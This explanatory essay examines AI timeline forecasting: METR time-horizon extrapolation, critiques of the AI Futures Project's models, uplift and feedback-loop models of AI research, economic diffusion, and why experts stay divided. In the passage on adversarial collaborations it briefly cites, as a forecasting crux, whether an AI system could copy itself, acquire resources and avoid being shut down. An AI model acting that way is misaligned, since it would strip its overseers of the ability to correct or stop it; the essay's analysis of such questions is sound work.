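These arguments make it plausible that the trend will speed up eventually, but they are little help in estimating when the speed-up will start or how strong it will be, and the date depends on both. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, changing r from 0.9 to 0.92 moves the infinite horizon from 40 months away to 50. With r = 0.99, it is 400 months away, more than 33 years. A few years of noisy measurements can't reliably distinguish these values of r.

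Thomas Kwa found the same sensitivity in the much larger model that the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. He reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that this one setting could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

### titotal's critique and the reply

The AI Futures Project published its first timeline models in April 2025, along with the AI 2027 scenario. Both models forecast when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler model extended the trend in METR's time horizons. The other first forecast when AI would reach top human scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then added time for the remaining gaps between benchmarks and real work.

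That June, titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, examined the models and their code. He argued that the models lacked strong conceptual support and hadn't been checked against data, and that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model without at least one of these.

Much of his criticism was about the assumption of faster-than-exponential growth. The forecasters gave it a weight of about 45% and fixed r at 0.9, with no uncertainty. The time to an infinite horizon is then t/(1 − r), which doesn't depend on the current horizon. With the same first doubling time, an AI that starts from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one that starts from 15 minutes.

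titotal also ran the simpler model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI, although one of the forecasters had put the speed-up at between 3% and 30%. He found that the curve the forecasters had fitted to RE-Bench scores never entered the simulation, which used dates they had chosen themselves. And he drew six curves that could all pass for a fit to METR's data if one accepted plausible reasons for ignoring some of the points. They put superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to never.

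In their full reply, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo accepted several of these points. AI Futures Project reports that the poor fit to the past came largely from a bug, and that fixing it made the median nine months later. The changes, including corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of their own, moved the simpler model's median with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

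They rejected the broader conclusion. On the nanosecond example, they replied that anyone who lowers the current horizon should also lengthen the current doubling time, because the ease of each doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This is a good answer, but forecasters can apply it only if they know how doubling time changes with capability. They also said they should have given faster-than-exponential growth more than 45% weight.

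Lifland and Kokotajlo's main defence was that people can't avoid making decisions that depend on AI timelines. Someone considering law school has to make some assumption about whether AI will transform legal work before the degree pays off. Refusing to estimate the date often amounts to assuming it is far away. They think a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

I think both sides are partly right. A flawed model can still be worth using, and titotal offered no better one, but that doesn't make the model's date trustworthy. The corrections moved the median by 27 months, and the forecasters admit that they published the model without checking how well it fitted past data. That basic check would probably have exposed the bug.

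Lifland also explained on AXRP how he chose the most important setting. For the original model, he more or less settled on 0.9 because it seemed reasonable. For the next one, he first wrote down how hard various jumps in task length seemed to him, without looking at what they implied for the date. Comparing jumps of hours with jumps of weeks implied a factor of about 0.93, while comparing weeks with years implied about 0.7. He settled on a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted the past badly.

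AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the new model predicted full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than the old one. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

### Forecasting without time horizons

Kwa responded to these problems by leaving time horizons out of his model, which has 8 settings, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's. It tracks f, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. People do the rest, so AI multiplies the speed of the work by 1/(1 − f). If AI can do a quarter of the tasks, work goes 1.33 times as fast, and if it can do half, twice as fast. As computing power and algorithms improve, f rises along an S-shaped curve towards 100% without ever reaching it.

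With Kwa's settings, the median date for 99% automation is 2032. That date depends mostly on how quickly algorithmic improvements get harder to find and how much better AI must become to automate each further share of the work. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and calls the settings educated guesses. The model is easier to understand than its larger rival but has no better track record, and Kwa says that testing it on earlier years probably isn't feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

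In August 2026, the AI Futures Project adopted a new main method, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. An uplift of 1 means that AI provides no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the part above 1. In the simplest version, with Kokotajlo's settings, (uplift − 1) doubles every five months. An automated coder arrives when uplift reaches 20, which means that (uplift − 1) has reached 19. If u is the present uplift, the number of months needed is

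5 × log₂(19 ÷ (u − 1)).

| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Doublings needed | Months needed | Arrival, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | Upper end of METR's measurements | 6.6 | 33 | Spring 2029 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median estimate | 4.2 | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 4x | Average in an Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 2.7 | 13 | Autumn 2027 |

This method has an advantage over time horizons because its forecast depends much less on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x, the median in the project's full model, delays the 2x forecast by less than four months. The corresponding disagreement about the time-horizon threshold moved the date by more than two years.

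The present uplift and its growth rate are harder to estimate. METR's figure is probably too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part in the study. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so the staff survey's figure is probably too high.

Seven months earlier, the uplift estimate from similar surveys was 1.25x. The amount above 1x had therefore grown from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because one unusually strong model had distorted the trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because he deferred to colleagues who thought growth was slower. Starting from an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 3.5 months instead of five makes the forecast date for the automated coder about six months earlier.

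In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Entering 12x in the formula would put an automated coder four months away. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

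METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) can't go into the formula either, because it measures the company's overall progress, including gains from causes other than AI. The estimate also surprised well-informed people such as the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Greenblatt's private estimate of uplift was one of the inputs to Kokotajlo's 2x.

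Better measurements may be hard to get. The obvious experiment is to have engineers do some of their work without AI and compare the results, but Filan says on AXRP that METR has struggled to find people willing to work without it.

### When three methods agree

The AI Futures Project now combines three methods: time horizons, uplift and revenue. For the revenue method, the forecasters start with a past trend, in which the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. They extend this trend and guess how much revenue the company will have when it first builds an automated coder.

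Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. He called the results independent and became slightly more confident in them. He had some reason to, since he says he guessed the settings before calculating the dates, which makes it less likely that he adjusted the settings until the dates matched.

But the three methods are not independent evidence. Kokotajlo chose the starting point, growth rate and threshold for each one, and someone who already expects automated coding around 2028 will probably find values that lead there more natural, even without calculating the result. All three methods also feed into the same larger model, with the same assumptions about computing power and research. And they partly measure the same events, since a strong new model from Anthropic raises the measured time horizon, the uplift for Anthropic's engineers and the company's revenue.

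Suppose three methods each give a date with a typical error of two years. If the errors are independent, the average of the three dates has a typical error of about 1.2 years. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the typical error is about 1.9 years, so adding the second and third methods barely reduces it. Strongly correlated methods also tend to agree whether or not they are right, so their agreement is weak evidence that the date is correct.

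A better test would be to give each method to a different forecaster, who would choose the settings without seeing the other results. The results would still not be fully independent, because the forecasters would have read the same surveys and used the same AI systems. Lifland says on AXRP that forecasts will keep depending on people's intuitions until people agree more on which trend to extend and what level of it would count as an automated coder.

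## Disagreement about what drives and what limits AI progress

Anyone who extends a trend assumes that whatever has driven it will continue, but forecasters disagree about what has driven AI progress. Sarma and colleagues group these disagreements into three issues: whether present methods can lead to AGI, how fast AI improves once it helps with AI research, and how fast the results spread through the economy. A forecaster can expect rapid progress on one and slow progress on another, so two forecasters who predict the same date may have different reasons.

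### Whether larger versions of present methods are enough

Language models get better when companies train them with more computing power and data. The improvement follows *scaling laws*, formulas that relate the size of a training run to how well the model predicts text. A common form is

error = E + A / C^b,

where C is the computing power used in training, E is the error that no amount of computing power removes, and A and b are constants fitted to past models. Sarma and colleagues count this regularity among the few inputs to AGI forecasts that carry real predictive information.

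But scaling laws predict only a model's prediction error, and nobody knows how to work out from that error whether the model will be able to run a laboratory. People who expect the trend to continue therefore rely partly on past experience, in which better prediction has kept bringing new abilities, including some that critics had ruled out.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models can't lead to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that text provides too little data. He estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, around 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest language models of the time. He concludes that AI must learn how the world works from video and other sensory data, and needs a different design to do so. The amount of data can't fully explain why children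 become intelligent, though, since those born blind do too.

Another of his arguments is mathematical. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer permanently off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

(1 − e)^n.

If each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer has no errors 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never does. The math is right, but it assumes that a model can't notice a mistake and go back to correct it.

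That assumption is hard to reconcile with recent mathematics. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Their proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It originally had 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. If this account is correct, long chains of machine reasoning can succeed despite many errors, at least where a computer catches them.

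Some older claims about what AI can't do also look wrong now. In 2022, LeCun said that no model trained on text alone, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly answer what happens to the object.

The same year, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed five things he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029. They included turning arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The Riemann result provides no evidence about the cooking prediction, but it makes the one about proofs look doubtful three years early. However, it was only one proof, made with a mathematician's help, and Marcus's prediction was about arbitrary proofs.

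The case that AI progress needs new ideas is stronger than this record suggests. In METR's November tests, AI did much worse on tasks that need judgement than on tasks with checkable answers. Zvi, who thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility, still finds AI remarkably bad at writing. Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to work together with explicit logical systems, and he could reasonably count a language model paired with a proof checker as an example. The central question is whether skills that models learn from checkable problems carry over to work that nobody can check automatically.

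The most detailed evidence on what is driving current progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's recent acceleration. The extra speed must therefore have come from something else, such as better algorithms, data or training methods. Companies have been pursuing both scaling and new ideas, so the two are only partly competing explanations of progress.

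LeCun could be right that new ideas are needed but wrong about how long they will take to find, because present models might become good enough at AI research to find those ideas themselves.

A fair test of LeCun's and Marcus's views would use long, messy tasks that expert judges score without knowing which model did them. It would count against their views if successive models of the same basic design kept improving on these tasks, and in their favour if the models levelled off on them while still improving at mathematics and coding.

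### Whether AI research by AI feeds on itself

In a feedback loop, better AI does more research, which produces better AI. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and progress speeds up only if AI's research ability grows faster than that difficulty.

A simple model makes the condition exact. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed set of chips can do when running it. Let R be all the research done so far, and suppose that

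S = R^r,

where r measures how well research pays off. On fixed hardware, suppose also that the amount of new research per month is proportional to S.

To double S, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling requires the same factor again, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one. But S is now twice as high, so the research also goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

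2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 9.9 years |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. When it slows, the software still improves without limit and AI does all the research, but there is no explosion. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho tried to estimate r for several kinds of software and got values above and below 1, with wide margins of error.

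The model leaves out experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing new training methods takes a lot of computing power. If the hardware stayed fixed, a million AI researchers would have to run their experiments on the same chips that a thousand had used.

Suppose research speed is proportional to labour to the power a, multiplied by computing power for experiments to the power 1 − a. If labour grows with S but computing power does not, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. With r = 2 and a = 0.5, this factor is 1, so the acceleration disappears. Progress speeds up only if a × r is greater than 1.

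Even this may be too generous, because the formula lets extra labour substitute for experiments without limit. If some experiments are indispensable, adding more researchers eventually contributes almost nothing. But better software can reduce the compute each experiment needs, and better researchers can choose more useful experiments. Hardware isn't fixed either, since companies keep buying chips. The model therefore covers only whether software progress could accelerate without faster growth in hardware.

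#### What a doubling of progress implies

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses the same reasoning to estimate how much AI must already be speeding up research labour if METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled, mostly because of AI. She didn't work on METR's study or see the unredacted version.

Cotra notes that a model's capability depends on both training compute and software efficiency. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to more than double for overall progress to double. She calculates that it would have to be roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast if software normally accounts for between half and two thirds of progress. She then uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate and AI's share of it.

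Next she assumes that labour and experiments matter equally (a = 0.5). With no extra computing power for experiments, labour then has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times. Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra ends up with an uplift of about 10 times, which she compares to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside the company.

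The amount of labour needed depends heavily on how important experiments are. If labour has a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times needs only 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour. With a weight of 0.3, it needs 10 to 39 times as much.

Cotra notes that her figure is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's employees reported in informal polls. The match only weakly supports her figure, since METR itself gives those polls little weight. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

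#### How good the evidence from Anthropic is

METR had unusual access to Anthropic for an eleven-week investigation, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests. They compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

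The estimate of 1.9 times the old rate depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

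The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Zvi notes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. The case for a sustained acceleration depends on unreleased models, whose training runs finished between July and October.

METR adds that the index consists of well-specified tasks that a computer or language model can score. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much, and that METR's team disagreed about some of the findings. According to Infobae, METR also thinks that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The error could also be in the other direction, because automating more research tasks could speed up progress again.

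Outsiders can't resolve these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says it is hard to know by how much.

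Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI automation of research as a plausible cause. The company has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, although METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

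All this is fairly good evidence that AI is now speeding up AI research, but much weaker evidence that the speedup will keep growing. The pace of progress can double because AI takes over the easier parts of the work, then stay at the new rate because people or experiments limit how fast the rest can go. Humans still direct research at Anthropic, and McCandlish summarises METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

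Cotra's argument about easy ideas is a partial answer. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress can stay at twice its old rate only if AI's help keeps growing, so a sustained doubling would show that AI is at least offsetting the rising difficulty. r is meant to measure whether AI will do more than that, but a single year of data from one company isn't enough to determine r. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next twelve months but has little confidence in that finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

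Paul Christiano expects the loop to become much stronger. In his lectures, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he predicts much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. The comparison supports his view only to the extent that AI research resembles mathematics. Checking a proof by computer takes little time and compute, while a training experiment can take weeks on thousands of chips. Still, many AI research results come with a clear score, which makes the field easier to automate than most.

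Ramez Naam disagrees, because the OpenAI figures he uses show slower gains on the company's real work than METR's task horizons suggest. Both readings can be right if progress has accelerated mainly on tasks with clear answers. Which one matters more for the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, depends on how much of that research consists of such tasks and whether people can do the rest fast enough.

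Better measurements could narrow the disagreement. OpenAI has published data on how its models have improved over time in *perplexity*, a measure of how badly they predict text, and Zvi reports that OpenAI wants other companies to do the same. Perplexity is harder to improve by training for particular tests, but it is also a poor guide to how well models do messy work. The most useful data would show how much software progress companies make each year as their models improve, and how much computing power they use for experiments. If progress keeps accelerating while that computing power grows at its old rate, a × r is probably above 1, but if the acceleration fades, the loop is weaker than Christiano thinks.

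### How fast capability changes the economy

Powerful AI could exist for years without making much difference to most people's work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares the spread of AI to that of electricity and the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products from it, and adopting those products and reorganising work around them. A breakthrough in the laboratory doesn't remove delays in the later stages. For example, a hospital can't hand over diagnosis to a model just because the model passed a medical exam. It first needs evidence that the system is safe with its own patients, rules about who is liable for mistakes, and new routines for its staff. They expect such limits to be strictest where errors do the most harm.

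Kwa's formula for the speed of AI research also applies to other work, and it suggests change will be slow. Even if AI does 90% of a job instantly, output rises tenfold at most, and only if there is demand for ten times as much. In most organisations, approvals, meetings and physical work would soon account for nearly all the remaining time.

Anthropic may be an example. Its employees are probably among the most intensive users of AI, and they report a 12-fold uplift, yet the company's measured progress has only about doubled. The employees are probably exaggerating somewhat, but by Cotra's calculation, even a real tenfold uplift in labour could result in progress only about doubling.

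Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist who co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, makes a similar point about society. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, citing The Guardian, reports his view that people are beginning to recognise the enormous inertia of the real world, which will delay complete social change. He said this before most of this year's acceleration, but faster progress inside AI companies doesn't by itself reduce that inertia.

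One reply is that AI might speed up its own adoption. Another is that the most dramatic scenarios don't depend on wide adoption, because a feedback loop requires AI to automate research at only one leading company. That company could build a far more capable system while hospitals are still working out who is liable for a wrong diagnosis.

This reply is a strong answer to the claim that slow adoption makes an intelligence explosion impossible. It is a much weaker argument for rapid economic growth, because very capable AI would still need factories, power stations and permission to use them.

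Revenue is one of the few economic measures available every few months. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) lists the question of why revenue growth is slowing if AI progress has doubled as one of the interview's topics. Slow adoption is one possible reason. Another is that most of the evidence for a doubling comes from unreleased models, which customers can't buy. Revenue growth can also slow in percentage terms because the companies are now so large. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence about capability, and somewhat better evidence that capability inside a company doesn't immediately become economic value outside it.

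Some people who doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion still expect rapid economic change. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* describes a 2025 interview in which Erdil and Besiroglu put AGI in 2045 or later and thought an intelligence explosion was implausible. They still expected the economy eventually to double every year or two, or grow by about 41% to 100% a year. Most of the economists in the study by Ezra Karger and colleagues didn't expect growth above 4% even if AI progressed rapidly before 2030. The two forecasts cover different periods, but the gap between them is still very large.

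Cotra has found that people's views on AI risk are closely related to how much they expect AI to speed up science and technology. In her interview with Robert Wiblin, she describes expert estimates of AI's impact that differ by a factor of a thousand, and says each side has an explanation of why the other is systematically wrong.

Productivity statistics will eventually show who is right about the economy, but they are published late and don't separate the effect of AI from other causes. A quicker test would measure how long it takes, after a model first has a particular ability, for most firms that could benefit to start using it. If that delay keeps shrinking, the comparison with electricity will become less convincing. If firms adopt AI quickly but their output hardly rises, the work that still needs humans is more likely to be what limits growth.

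### What separates Kokotajlo and Erdil

In a November 2026 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, Kokotajlo put the odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at above 50%, and Erdil put them at about 20%.

Erdil's figure, a one in five chance of an explosion within little more than two years, is higher than his earlier statements would suggest. In the 2025 interview on Patel's site, he and Besiroglu argued that AGI would take another three decades and that even reasoning models lacked abilities that animals have. His median for full automation is now 2040. The one in five figure is also hard to reconcile with a belief that an explosion is implausible, so he has evidently moved a long way towards Kokotajlo.

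Their earlier arguments suggest which causal beliefs still divide them. Erdil has treated acting independently over long periods as a much harder problem than skill at particular tasks. He discussed the implications with Matthew Barnett in a conversation published by Epoch AI, in which Barnett expected AI to transform the economy decades sooner than Erdil did. If Erdil is right, a model can prove theorems and write excellent code and still be far from able to run a research programme.

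Erdil has also put more weight on things that have to improve alongside AI software, including hardware and complementary inventions elsewhere in the economy. In the feedback model, he expects computing power and experiments to be harder to replace with extra AI labour. On this view, progress depends on a broad build-up of technology and investment, which can make the economy grow explosively without sudden, rapid AI progress inside one company.

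Kokotajlo expects AI companies to automate research first and the rest of the economy later. The automation of coding is already well advanced, and his colleagues see *research taste*, the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments, as the main reason companies still need human researchers. Once AI has good enough taste, he expects it to accelerate research, even if the wider economy has not yet been automated. According to Zvi, METR's report had a large effect on Kokotajlo's forecast.

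The difference between 20% and 50% may come from fairly modest disagreements about two steps. In an invented example, one person thinks AI has a 75% chance of being able to take over AI research in time, and a 70% chance of then setting off an explosion before the deadline, which multiply to about 53%. Another person puts the same chances at 50% and 40%, which multiply to 20%. Both think each step is quite possible, but their final estimates are far apart.

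The next year should provide evidence on both steps. If AI starts choosing and running successful research projects without much human direction, Erdil will seem too pessimistic about its ability to do long-term independent work. Kokotajlo will seem to have overestimated the feedback loop if, despite much better models, progress at Anthropic is still only about twice its old rate at the end of 2027.

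## Why shared evidence does not end the disagreement

The next year's evidence should move Kokotajlo and Erdil in the same direction, but it may not make them agree. How far a result should move someone depends on what they believed beforehand and on how strongly they think the result favours one view over the other. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

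The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result if progress is fast, divided by its probability if progress is slow.

Suppose Ann gives fast progress a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1) and Ben gives it 5% (1 to 19). They then see a result that both consider four times as likely if progress is fast than if it is not. Ann's odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%, and Ben's rise to 4 to 19, or 17%. Each further independent result of the same strength multiplies both their odds by four.

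| Results seen | Ann | Ben | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 45 |
| One | 80% | 17% | 63 |
| Two | 94% | 46% | 48 |
| Three | 98% | 77% | 21 |
| Four | 99.6% | 93% | 7 |

Neither Ann nor Ben has reasoned badly. After the first result, their estimates are further apart in percentage points than before, even though both moved in the same direction. Ann's odds stay 19 times Ben's throughout, and the percentages converge only because neither can go above 100%.

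Shared evidence does eventually bring people closer to agreement, as long as there is enough of it and the results are independent. AI forecasters often can't count on independent results, because one strong new model can raise several measurements at once. They may also have too little evidence, if fast progress leaves little time to collect it before transformative AI arrives.

In theory, Ann and Ben could also learn from each other's opinions, but this wouldn't guarantee agreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper on how groups should act when their members disagree, cites a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann. Under this theorem, two rational people's current probabilities must be equal if they started with the same prior and if those probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge between them. The theorem doesn't apply to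 Ann and Ben because they start with different priors.

### When one result means different things

The example assumed that Ann and Ben agree on the likelihood ratio. Forecasters often don't.

MMLU is a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, close to the 90% that human experts score. The best models then all had similar scores near the top, so the test could no longer distinguish between them.

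One reader might think such a score is 80% likely if AI is progressing fast towards general ability and 20% likely if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 4. Another might think that companies will train towards any popular test until their models pass it, so the score is 80% likely if progress is fast and 70% likely if it isn't, a ratio of only 1.14. If both readers started out 50% confident that AI is progressing fast towards general ability, the first is now 80% confident and the second 53%.

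The second reader has some evidence for this suspicion. When researchers hid answer options from MMLU questions, GPT-4 correctly guessed them 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training. Sarma and colleagues also describe how Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model on a public leaderboard under nearly the same name as the version it released.

But this kind of doubt goes too far if someone decides after every high score that the test was a bad one, because then no test result can change their mind. To guard against this, forecasters can say before a test is run which scores would change their forecasts and by how much. They would then be arguing about the likelihood ratio before either side knows whom the result will favour.

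Some evidence should hardly change anyone's forecast because opposing views predict it about equally well. For example, Danish data showed almost no effect of language models on the labour market up to early 2024. People who expect AI to spread slowly would predict that, but so would people who expect a delay followed by rapid change, as happened with electricity. Both sides can still quote the study in their favour.

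### Where the priors come from

Many priors come from a *reference class*, a set of past cases that someone treats as comparable to the present one. Ben might see AI as one more major technology, count twenty of them since the industrial revolution, and judge that none changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Laplace's rule would then give the next one a 1/22 chance of doing so, a little under 5%. This is roughly his prior, although he could have got a different number by counting technologies differently.

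Another reference class is earlier predictions about AI, which have a mostly poor record. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 of them, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from forecasts that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction. Overconfidence about technology also predates computers. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining in the 1900s and concluded that progress would shoot up towards infinity by 2025 at the latest.

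Past failed forecasts of AI are a good reason to distrust confident dates. They are a weaker reason to expect AI to arrive late, because people in 1960 could have predicted it too early whether it was going to arrive in 2030 or in 2130. Recent forecasts may also be wrong, but they don't fit the old pattern of always putting AI twenty years away, since the expected wait on Metaculus has shrunk so much.

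Ann might look at economic growth instead. For most of history the world economy grew by a small fraction of 1% a year, and over the past century it has grown by around 3% a year. To someone who takes this long view, another acceleration doesn't seem strange, because growth has sped up enormously before. Someone who looks only at the last few decades sees that productivity growth has slowed in most industrialised countries. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that the productivity of research itself halves about every 13 years. Even people who agree that economic growth is the right comparison can therefore get opposite priors from it, depending on which period they look at.

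No rule determines the correct reference class, but people can use more than one. If Ben thought Ann's comparison was as good as his own, he could average the two priors and start at 27.5%. One result with a ratio of 4 would then raise his estimate to 60%, compared with 17% if he had started from his original prior.

### What happens when the two sides talk

If people disagree mainly because they haven't heard each other's best arguments, long discussions should reduce the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried such discussions twice, mostly on the danger from AI and only partly on dates.

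The first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in the summer of 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, and revised them after reading what other teams had written. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Sarma and colleagues note that the two groups still disagreed substantially after months of discussion.

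However, the discussions may not have been very good. One participant complained afterwards that only about a third of his group took part. The institute followed up in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people on opposite sides work together to find out why they disagree. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed account of it.

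This time there were 22 participants. The "concerned" group were AI experts, and the "sceptical" group were mostly superforecasters. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover) by 2100. The concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

As odds, these forecasts are about 1 to 4 and 1 to 832, which differ by a factor of roughly 200. The sceptics would need five independent results, each four times as likely if the concerned group is right as if the sceptics are, to think a catastrophe more likely than not. The same results would raise the concerned group's forecast above 99%.

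The participants also looked for *cruxes*, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* focuses on those that will be answered by 2030. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to a leading crux would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

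The sceptics and the concerned group had expectations for the years before 2030 that were too similar for those years to settle much. They disagreed more deeply about how to think about the question. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group gave more weight to arguments about what very capable AI would do. This is close to a disagreement over reference classes, and a few weeks of discussion did little to resolve it.

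Much of the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of AI extinction must come from different views of what happens after AGI arrives, rather than from different timelines. The tournament also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists. The median superforecaster thought this more likely than not by 2100, though not by 2050. The experts expected it sooner, but because the superforecasters' probability for 2100 was already above 50%, the experts' probability can't have been more than twice as high. Their estimate of AI extinction by that year was eight times as high.

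Some of the disagreement is about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next thousand years. They apparently accept parts of the argument but expect events to happen far more slowly.

Some scholars in other fields have also finished adversarial collaborations without changing their beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports how participants described the effect on their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to put in either group.

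### What people disagree about in public

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the same kind of disagreement without bringing anyone together. They used several language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, including ones the speakers left unstated. Two people checked a sample covering thirty speakers.

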